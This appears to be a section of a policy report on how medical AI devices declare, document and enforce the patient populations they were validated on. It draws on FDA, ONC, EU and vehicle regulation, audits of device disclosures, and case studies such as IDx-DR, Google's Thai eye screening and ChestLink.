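| Inputs: compatible equipment, and how to prepare the data | The one approved camera, with instructions for taking a sharp photo |
| Development data: sources, sites, sample size, demographics, and how experts set the right answers | Archived photos of adults from named hospitals |
| Validation data: the same details, plus the study's design and main goals | Adults at primary care clinics, without previous laser treatment |
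| Performance: results with confidence intervals, including results by patient group, site and equipment | Sensitivity and specificity by age group, sex and clinic, for one camera only |
| Known limitations | No teenagers, no other cameras, and no test on rare eye diseases |

FDA wants the label to include limitations even when they are not serious enough for a formal warning. Its example is a training set with only a few patients who have a rare form of a disease. If the model suggests that diagnosis, the user should know how little data supports it. The eye model cannot suggest the rare eye disease, so none of its results would prompt that patient's doctor to look up the limitation on the label.

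The draft also covers the evidence behind the label. FDA recommends that validation data sufficiently represent the intended patients. It asks whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example because they come from completely different clinical sites. It also warns that a test will not expose a model's reliance on an irrelevant clue, such as a ruler, if the validation data contain the same clue.

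Makers can also put limits where users will see them. FDA points out that software can display information on the screen or send alerts when a user needs it. The eye-screening company could show "not tested on patients under 18" next to a teenager's result. The draft recommends that makers treat missing or misunderstood information as a risk and explain how they control it, but leaves the method to them.

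*Model cards*, the short documents that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, are optional. The FDA considers the format helpful for organizing a label and provides an example that makers can adapt.

The draft has little legal force. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something without requiring it, and a maker can choose another approach that satisfies the law. The draft is also marked "not for implementation". FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two publication priorities. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, published in October, still described the document as a draft. Makers still have reason to read it, because FDA based it on its experience reviewing AI devices and its reviewers may ask for the same information.

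### Why doctors may go beyond the label

A label restricts the company that sells a device much more than the doctor who uses it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. A doctor may therefore run the eye model on the 15-year-old, although the company may not promote it for that use. The doctor must still meet the standard of care under state law, and the hospital can forbid such use. In 2022 Congress added an exception by allowing FDA to ban a device for one use while leaving it on the market for others.

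Doctors may use a device in ways its label doesn't list because FDA regulates products, while the states and the medical profession regulate practice. This is useful because makers often leave children out of their studies, and a strict ban on unlisted uses would leave children's doctors with fewer tools. But it also means a device can spread to patients for whom nobody has measured its accuracy.

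The risk of off-label use is harder to justify when software works alone. A doctor who uses an instrument off label can often judge from the patient whether it is working. But if the eye model returns "no referral" and no clinician looks at the photograph, nobody may notice a missed case. It is also unclear how well the exemption fits a program that staff run on everyone who comes in, because the exemption protects a practitioner's decision about a patient, and there may not have been one.

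US law lets the maker decide how strictly the software enforces its limits. The law would allow the doctor to use the program on the 15-year-old, but the maker can block that use by having the program reject everyone under 18, or leave it possible by having the program answer with a warning.

### Thirty-one attributes for health records software

FDA cannot regulate some prediction software. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a device, which Congress narrowed in the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act excludes certain programs that advise a clinician, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. It does not exclude programs that analyse medical images, so the eye model remains a device.

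A different part of the US government, the health department's technology office (ASTP/ONC), covers many of the programs inside electronic health records. It runs a certification scheme for records software, which is voluntary, but Medicare's payment rules give hospitals and doctors a strong reason to use certified products. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified software supports the care given by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

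The office's HTI-1 rule added a transparency requirement, which has applied since January 2025. If a developer supplies a predictive tool as part of certified software, users must be able to read a plain-language description of its "source attributes". There are 31 of these, as *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* notes, and the rule sorts them into nine groups:

| Group | Number | What the developer describes |
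|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding, and what the output means |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, situations or populations to avoid, and known risks and limitations |
| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data, which inputs the tool uses, and how relevant the data are to the place of use |
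| Fairness | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where, by whom, on whom and how someone tested the tool on outside data |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on internal and outside data, and any studies of patient outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | Monitoring of validity and fairness, including on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

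Under the two attributes on out-of-scope use, the company has to name the patients or situations to avoid, such as teenagers, eyes with laser scars or photographs from another camera. A statement of intended use, such as "for adults with diabetes", identifies the patients the company had in mind but can leave out these exclusions.

The rule does not require the developer to test the tool on outside data. If nobody has validated it externally, the software can indicate that the information is unavailable, which at least makes the gap visible. The software also does not have to apply the cautions. A health record usually contains the patient's age and diagnoses, so a program could often check them against the populations to avoid, but the rule requires only text that a person can read.

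The law is less clear for hospitals that build their own tools. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* argues that a hospital takes on the developer's duties when its own model gives recommendations inside a certified record. That reading seems too broad, because the requirement is a condition for certifying software and applies to tools the certified developer supplies. A hospital may still have good reason to write the same document for its own staff.

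### The proposal to remove the attributes

The same office now wants to withdraw the requirement. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the scheme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would delete all the source-attribute requirements, which the office calls "model card" requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* adds that the proposal would also remove the related risk-management duties.

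According to Reed Smith, the office's reasons are that nobody has shown the attributes to be clinically useful and that removing them fits the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The wider proposal also aims to reduce costs for developers and health-care providers. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability (HTI-5)*, however, describes the requirements as narrow but among the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in health care. The government introduced them expecting that they would help clinicians judge whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

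The lack of proven benefit is a weak argument for repeal, because the attributes had been compulsory for less than a year when the office proposed to remove them, which left little time to study their effect on care. They could also be useful even if no doctor reads them at the bedside, since a hospital can consult them when it decides whether to switch a tool on and for which patients. The better argument for repeal is that developers can satisfy the requirement with vague wording, like the out-of-scope statements for open-source models that no clinic could apply to a patient. But that is also a reason to ask for more precise wording. Repeal would matter most for tools that FDA does not regulate, because few other federal rules require their developers to say which patients the tools are unsuitable for.

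ASTP/ONC published the proposal on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. In August 2026 its website still presented HTI-5 as a proposed rule. According to Holland & Knight (2026), if the office adopts the proposal unchanged, the model card requirements will end on the day it publishes the final rule. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers not to remove anything before then, because the existing requirements apply until a final rule replaces them.

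### Patient groups in European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It calls the maker's declared use the *intended purpose*, as set out in the label, the instructions, sales material and the maker's clinical evaluation. The instructions must specify the indications, contraindications, patient target groups and intended users, as appropriate. The technical documentation, which the maker keeps for inspection, must also cover matters such as patient selection criteria.

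The regulation connects the declaration to evidence by requiring the maker to name the same target groups in its clinical evaluation plan and forbidding it to suggest uses beyond those for which it assessed the device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent certifying body, called a *notified body*, has to check the maker's work. The eye-screening company could not write "people with diabetes" in its instructions and leave the notified body to assume that this included children.

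The regulation does not specifically require software to recognize an unsuitable patient, but its rules on risk come close. The maker has to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and then deal with them in a fixed order:

1. remove or reduce the risk through safe design;
2. add protective measures, including alarms if necessary, for risks that remain;
3. give users warnings, contraindications and, where appropriate, training.

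A warning in the instructions is therefore the last resort. The eye-screening company can foresee that clinics will sometimes submit blurred photographs, and software can measure blur, so the company would need a good reason to rely on a warning alone. The same applies to the 15-year-old if the program receives the date of birth. The argument is much weaker for the rare eye disease, because the company may not know a reliable way to detect it.

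### Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body has to assess. These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review. Makers of standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, have until 2 December 2027. Makers of systems in products that already have their own safety law, including medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write technical standards, and makers who follow them will be presumed to comply, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The duties on medical devices could still change, because the amendment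 also contains a relief mechanism for particular sectors, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

**Article 13** covers what makers must tell *deployers*, the organizations that use a system. The instructions must include:

- the intended purpose;
- the accuracy that the maker has tested and that users can expect, with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse;
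- when appropriate, performance for the specific groups on whom the maker intends the system to be used;
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training and test data.

The duty to report results by group covers only people within the intended purpose. For the eye model, that could mean separate figures for older and younger adults, but not for teenagers. The company would have to address teenagers, if at all, as a foreseeable misuse that creates a risk. It would more naturally cover the other camera in the input specifications.

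**Article 14** requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, watch for anomalies, avoid relying on it too much, and decide not to use it in a particular situation. This leaves much of the work of detecting unsuitable cases to people. A nurse can see that a photograph is blurred, and she may know that the patient is 15. But she is unlikely to spot a rare disease when the system confidently reports "no referral", so the right to override the system gives that patient little protection.

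**Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system outside "predetermined boundaries", which is almost a definition of abstention. But a recital does not create a duty of its own.

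The Act will also restrict users more than US law does. Article 26 requires deployers to take measures to ensure they follow the instructions. Deployers that control the input data must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A European clinic that ran the eye model on a 15-year-old against the maker's instructions could break the Act once the duty applies. Makers that breach their own duties will risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

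### FDA's discussion paper on generative devices

All these rules work best when a maker can describe a product's inputs in advance. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which can accept open-ended questions and give varied answers. In a passage quoted by Digital Health Insights, FDA wrote that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", just as a medical school cannot test a student on every situation a doctor might meet.

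FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not law, and it states that it "does not represent draft or final guidance", proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. FDA has also left open whether it has the legal power to adopt the paper's ideas.

The central idea is to examine a device somewhat as medicine examines doctors, with standard tests followed by checks in realistic clinical conditions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain authorization, lists ten elements that the standard tests could cover. Three of them concern safety:

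- **Recognition and escalation.** The device should direct patients to urgent care when they need it. Sending everyone to the emergency department also counts as a failure.
- **Staying within scope.** Testers would try to draw the device outside its declared use with hostile prompts, emotional pressure and conversations that drift gradually. A device that refuses too much fails as well.
- **Calibration, uncertainty and deferral.** The device should know when to hand a question to a clinician. False confidence about disputed or outdated information is a safety failure.

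Together these would go further than a declaration, because the maker would have to show how the device behaves at the edge of its scope. They would also count needless refusals, as some language model tests do. The paper does not settle how many needless refusals are acceptable for each dangerous answer avoided, because FDA has not proposed numerical limits for either kind of error.

The tests would apply to the finished product. Wilson Sonsini points out that a score for the underlying language model would probably not show that the device is competent, because prompts, safeguards and the user interface change the device's behaviour. FDA also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a delayed appointment or nothing at all. That comparison is relevant to the 15-year-old at a clinic with no human grader.

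FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeated standard tests, checks for changes in the patient population, and clinician reviews of a sample of real cases. Innolitics strongly favours the exchange, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a product at one time, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA has accepted the principle before but has been reluctant to apply it, and that the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers.

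Monitoring can miss rare cases. If one patient in 1,000 has a particular eye disease and clinicians review 500 randomly chosen cases, they have only a 39% chance of seeing a patient with the disease. It would be better to also review cases that a detector has flagged, but this helps only if the detector responds to the disease.

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the term "competency", which might suggest that a device has general clinical ability. The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks under defined conditions of use, with results that show where a system performs reliably and where it does not. This is close to asking for a validated population, and a maker could meet the request within FDA's approach, since FDA also wants to test devices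 for their intended use.

Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported in November that FDA plans to develop a policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could still take months or years. In 2019, FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in general, and the main guidance documents came years later. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, is also at an early stage. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* covers the scope of a device's intended purpose and its validation, but it is a workshop report, not a policy position.

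### Cars that must recognize their limits

UN Regulation 157 sets a stricter standard for automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on a motorway. Countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, require these systems to meet the standard before they approve the car for sale. The first version, adopted in 2020, capped the speed at 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

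Engineers call the conditions in which an automated car may drive itself its *operational design domain*. They include the type of road, the speed and the weather, and serve much the same purpose as a medical model's validated population. Regulation 157 requires both a declaration and a response:

1. The maker declares to the approval authority the types of situation in which the system will ask the driver to take over.
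2. While active, the system must recognize all situations in which it needs to return control.
3. It then issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving while the driver prepares. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop first if nobody responds.
4. If the driver does not take over, the system slows the car to a stop. Unless there is a severe failure, it begins this manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand.

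At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. The system therefore has to monitor the driver as well as the road, checking that someone is in the seat, wearing a belt and available to take over. Medical device law has no general equivalent, so a screening model can decline a photograph without any check that a specialist is free to read it.

Part of the reason for the difference is that a car that stopped steering at the edge of its domain could kill someone within seconds. Many of the limits are also easier to measure, since maps show where a motorway ends and sensors can register heavy rain. Even so, no test can confirm that a car meets the duty to recognize "all" such situations, because the maker can declare only the types of situation it has thought of, and authorities can try only a sample of them.

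A similar rule for eye-screening software could require it to check the patient's age, the camera model and the sharpness of each photograph, and to pass the case to a named person if any fell outside the declared limits. The technology already exists, and the rule would deal with three of the five test cases. A duty to recognize every rare eye disease would be much harder to enforce, because neither the maker nor the regulator has a complete set of examples to test the software on.

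## Labels and refusals in devices already in use

A maker that has declared its device's limits could argue that it has done enough, because trained staff can read the label and exclude unsuitable patients. This argument depends on four premises:

1. The label describes the validated population.
2. The people who use the device read the label.
3. They can tell whether a patient fits it.
4. If the patient doesn't fit, they act on that.

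### What makers disclose about their tests

The FDA publishes the indications for use and a summary of the evidence for most AI devices it authorizes. Researchers have mostly audited these documents rather than the full labels, so manufacturers may tell customers more than the audits found.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 devices that FDA had listed by August 2024. It found a clinical performance study for 505 devices. For 218 it found an explicit statement that there had been no such study, and for the other 180 it found neither. Of the 505 studies, 145 included information on sex subgroups and 117 included information on age subgroups.

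Even basic facts about the test patients are often missing. In *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) found the patients' ages for only 242 of 876 devices. Separate results for different patient groups are rarer. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found them for 60 of 691 devices, usually by sex or age.

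Disclosure is improving from a low base. Lin and colleagues found separate results for 11 of the 437 devices in their sample authorized before 2021 and 49 of the 254 authorized from 2021 onwards. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 devices authorized in 2024. Of their summaries, 73 reported the sex of the test patients and 26 (15%) reported their race or ethnicity, compared with 3.6% for race or ethnicity in an earlier review of devices authorized up to 2023.

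In the largest audit, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered clinical trials linked to each device and found them for 34 devices. Three of these trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, and nine reported results for any subgroup. Almost all of the trials excluded children. The audit counted only registered trials, so a maker without one may still have measured its device's accuracy on stored images, as the makers of at least 193 devices in Windecker and colleagues' audit did.

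Most radiology AI products sold in Europe also failed to specify a patient population. *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the intended-use statements of 139 products on sale there in 2022. Only 29 named a patient population, and seven covered all six items that the relevant technical standards call for. One statement described its product only as "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". In 13 statements, a disclaimer contradicted the product's claims. For example, one chest X-ray product listed suspected findings and showed where they were, but its maker declared that it was not a diagnostic device. Statements for products certified under the current EU regulation named a population more often (10 of 32) than those for products certified under the older rules (19 of 107).

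Published research fills few of these gaps. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies of commercial radiology products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients in each age, sex or ethnic group and the product's performance for that group. The team also calculated how much an overall figure can hide. If a product's sensitivity is *S* and a group makes up a share *x* of the patients, the group's own sensitivity could be as low as

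1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

because every missed case could belong to that group. For one chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84%, tested on groups that were 47% women, the lowest possible figure for women is 66%. Strictly, *x* should be the group's share of patients who have the disease, which may differ from its share of everyone tested. If a group accounts for a tenth of the diseased patients, a product with a sensitivity of 90% could miss every case in it.

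### Missing evidence and recalls

Devices with little evidence behind them may also have more problems after launch. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, either to correct them or to take them back. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and authorization period.

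Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, re-examined the 903 devices in Windecker and colleagues' audit and found a weaker link between missing clinical studies and recalls. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but products that include hardware were also recalled much more often than software alone (12.1% compared with 2.1%). After the team adjusted for this and other differences, a typical device had an estimated 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the gap between them. The team also adjusted for problems reported after launch, and this adjustment could hide part of the effect if poor validation causes those problems.

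Neither study shows that the recalled devices failed on patients outside their validated populations. The recalled devices that Lin and colleagues list include a scanner loud enough to damage hearing and another with a faulty lock.

### Labels and children

Age is one of the easiest limits to state, yet many makers leave it out. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, read the indications for 948 devices and found no mention of age in 565. Only 42 devices had indications that specifically covered ages under 18, and none of those was for eyes. The word "pediatric" is also ambiguous, because FDA's device centre applies it to anyone under 22. That is probably why IDx-DR, the retinopathy system, is authorized for patients aged 22 and older.

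A device's label can also cover patients on whom the maker has not tested it. Brewster and colleagues found 149 devices labelled for use in children. The makers reported testing 28 of them on children and had tested 22 only on adults. For the other 99, the documents did not show whether any children had taken part.

Software for adults often does worse on children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that performance dropped in all but two. Sensitivity for small growths in the lungs, for example, was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children. The worst results were in children aged two or younger. None of the studies used retinal photographs, so the size of any drop for the 15-year-old is unknown. If an eye-screening device's label doesn't mention age, the clinic can't tell whether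 the maker tested the device on teenagers or never considered them.

### Whether staff read and follow the label

There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians read the labels of AI devices. In *Impact of AI on radiology*, a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, only 110 of the 420 respondents who had used certified AI tools knew both the tools' regulatory class and the rules for monitoring them after sale. A radiologist could know neither and still know which patients a tool is for, so the survey supports only a general doubt that clinicians read the labels. Coleman (2026) raises the same doubt in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, noting that doctors often neglect drug labels. Van Leeuwen and colleagues add that European makers rarely publish their intended-use statements, so buyers have difficulty checking the statements before purchase.

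A nurse who has read a good label can apply limits on age, camera and image quality, but not a limit on a rare disease that nobody has diagnosed. More broadly, Coleman points out that a patient can match the age, sex and race described on a label and still have an image unlike any in the test data, as with the 50-year-old woman whose eye was scarred by an injury.

Even a doctor who knows that a patient falls outside a device's indications may use the device anyway, as US law allows. Doctors routinely do the same with drugs. In *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*, 63 of 70 doctors interviewed said they prescribed drugs for unapproved uses, and about half of the 70 said they did so regularly. The comparison with devices is imperfect because some unapproved uses of drugs are supported by good evidence and are part of standard care.

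Makers can also weaken their own labels by advertising capabilities missing from a device's authorized indications. Almarie and colleagues cite a review that found this for nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market.

Safety reports show that misuse of AI devices is a problem. Macquarie University researchers analysed 266 incidents reported to FDA (*AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*). Most involved the data that went into the devices, but problems with how people used the devices were four times more likely to result in harm, according to a summary by AMIA (2023), the American medical informatics association. Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems for 12 of 43 recalled devices, more than for any other type of problem. These categories cover every kind of misuse, and none of the studies counted how often clinics use AI devices on patients outside the indications.

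Laborie and colleagues mention one warning about using a device on the wrong patients. In 2022, the American College of Radiology raised concerns about triage software, which moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. If a clinic uses a product trained on adults for patients of all ages, the software may fail to flag a child's urgent scan, which then waits behind the adult scans it did flag. This delay can do harm even though a radiologist eventually reads every scan.

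### IDx-DR's label and image check

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, has a detailed label and software that can refuse a case. The authorization limits which patients can be tested and covers only one camera, the Topcon NW400. FDA also advised against using the software on patients who are pregnant, who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, or who have symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

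If the photographs fail the software's quality check, the operator takes new ones, using drops to widen the patient's pupils if necessary. In the trial that led to the authorization, 852 participants had complete reference gradings. The software gave a result for 819 of them (96.1%) and gave no result for the other 33.

FDA attached conditions that now apply to all software of this type. The maker must:

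- test accuracy under the expected conditions of use;
- measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera;
- train users to take good photographs, and test whether the training works;
- describe the test patients and clinics on the label, and give accuracy with confidence intervals;
- warn users not to screen for diseases outside the indications.

These conditions address several weaknesses that the audits found in other devices' documents. But the conditions do not require the software to check whether a patient is eligible, so staff still have to ask about age, pregnancy and earlier treatment. The warning is the only protection for the patient with the rare eye disease.

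### Google's eye screening in Thailand

A strict image check can disadvantage patients in clinics that can't easily take good photographs. Google tested its retinopathy system in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses there took the photographs and had previously waited weeks for a specialist to read them. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed the clinics and reported in 2020 that the system had rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. Only two of the clinics had a screening room they could darken, and light in the room made good photographs harder to take.

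The study's protocol sent patients with rejected photographs to a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some patients could not easily travel there or would have to miss work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs they thought they could read themselves, and some spent time retaking them. The rejections may well have prevented wrong readings, but they inconvenienced patients. The team later changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed the rejected photographs along with the patient's medical records. This avoided some unnecessary journeys without making the software accept photographs it might misread.

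The software used in Moga, India, had the opposite problem. It accepted almost all the eyes that human graders judged impossible to grade. That clinic avoided most of the extra referrals, but patients with cataracts could receive a reading from a photograph that did not show the retina clearly. A maker therefore has to report both how many usable photographs its check rejects and how many unusable ones it accepts.

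### Chest X-rays reported without a radiologist

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It uses selective prediction, but the only answer it can give by itself is that a chest X-ray is normal. It issues that report only when it is highly confident, and passes every other X-ray to a radiologist.

Louis Plesner and colleagues tested it in 2023 on stored X-rays from 1,529 adults at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists had judged 429 of the X-rays normal and 1,100 abnormal.

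| | Normal X-rays | Abnormal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Software would report as normal | 120 | 10 |
| Software would pass to a radiologist | 309 | 1,090 |

The software caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with about 72% for the hospitals' original reports. But as a selective predictor, it had a coverage of 8.5% (130 of 1,529) and a selective risk of 7.7% (10 of 130). One of the ten abnormal X-rays it missed had a critical finding.

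The selective risk was high partly because 72% of these patients had an abnormal X-ray. If only 28% had one, as might happen in a clinic that sees healthier people, the same software would be wrong in about 1% of its "normal" reports and could handle about a fifth of all X-rays.

The rule protects patients whose X-rays the software classifies with low confidence, but it doesn't test whether a patient resembles those in the maker's studies. A child's X-ray classified as normal with high confidence would pass the rule unless the clinic or another part of the software checked the patient's age.

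### A similarity check before each use

Coleman's paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a market-oriented US think tank, proposes a check for unfamiliar patients called *Digital Similarity Analysis* (DSA). DSA would compare each medical image with the device's development data before the device reads it. If the image was an outlier, the doctor would get an alert and could decide not to use the device, seek a second assessment or trust its result less.

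The comparison would combine four measures:

1. how similar the image is to the training data as a whole;
2. what share of the training images are very similar to it;
3. how similar it is to the test data as a whole;
4. how similar it is to the closest single test image.

Similarity to the test data would count for more, because the maker used those images to measure the device's performance. The software would measure similarity with existing image-comparison methods, such as one that compares brightness and contrast and others that detect matching shapes. Clinics would upload their patients' images, and the maker or an outside company would run the software. This would keep the development data confidential, which Coleman considers essential for makers to cooperate.

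He prefers this to the main alternatives: independent certification, audits of the training data and asking doctors to judge the data's suitability. The first two can be expensive, especially for rural hospitals, and none of the three involves checking the individual patient's image. He also points out that excluding whole groups can deny a device to people for whom it would have worked.

DSA is a form of out-of-distribution detection, so it has the known weaknesses of unfamiliarity scores. It depends on general visual features capturing the differences that affect accuracy. To protect trade secrets, it would not use the device's internal features, so it could raise alerts over differences that don't affect the device's output and miss small ones that cause errors. Coleman acknowledges that an outlier is not necessarily an error, and that researchers still have to determine how dissimilar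 an image must be to justify an alert.

That research will need images from outside the development data, with known diagnoses, to show where accuracy falls. DSA would still depend on the kind of real-world data that Coleman hopes to avoid collecting, at least while researchers set its thresholds. The proposed score also counts an image as familiar if it closely resembles a test image, even one that the device got wrong. Heng and Soh's score avoids this by comparing a new case separately with the model's past successes and failures. Makers could do the same, since they already have the results they would need.

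For the five test cases, the four safeguards would probably work as follows:

| Case | Label | Image-quality check | Answering only if confident of "normal" | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photo | Works if staff notice the blur | Usually works | Sometimes works | Probably works |
| 15-year-old | Works if it gives an age limit and staff apply it | Fails | Unreliable | Probably fails |
| Another camera | Works if it lists cameras and staff check | Works only if the photo is poor | Sometimes works | Probably works |
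| Rare eye disease | Fails if undiagnosed | Fails | Unreliable | Depends on how visible the disease is |
| Borderline retinopathy | Patient fits the label | Photo passes | Sends the patient to a human | Photo probably passes |

Coleman wants DSA to be voluntary. He expects makers to offer it because hospitals would see their products as safer, and because offering it would show a good-faith effort to protect patients. But makers with the narrowest development data would have the most alerts to explain, and so the least reason to offer it. If tests first showed that the alerts pick out images the devices misread, hospitals could push these makers to offer DSA by refusing to buy devices without it.
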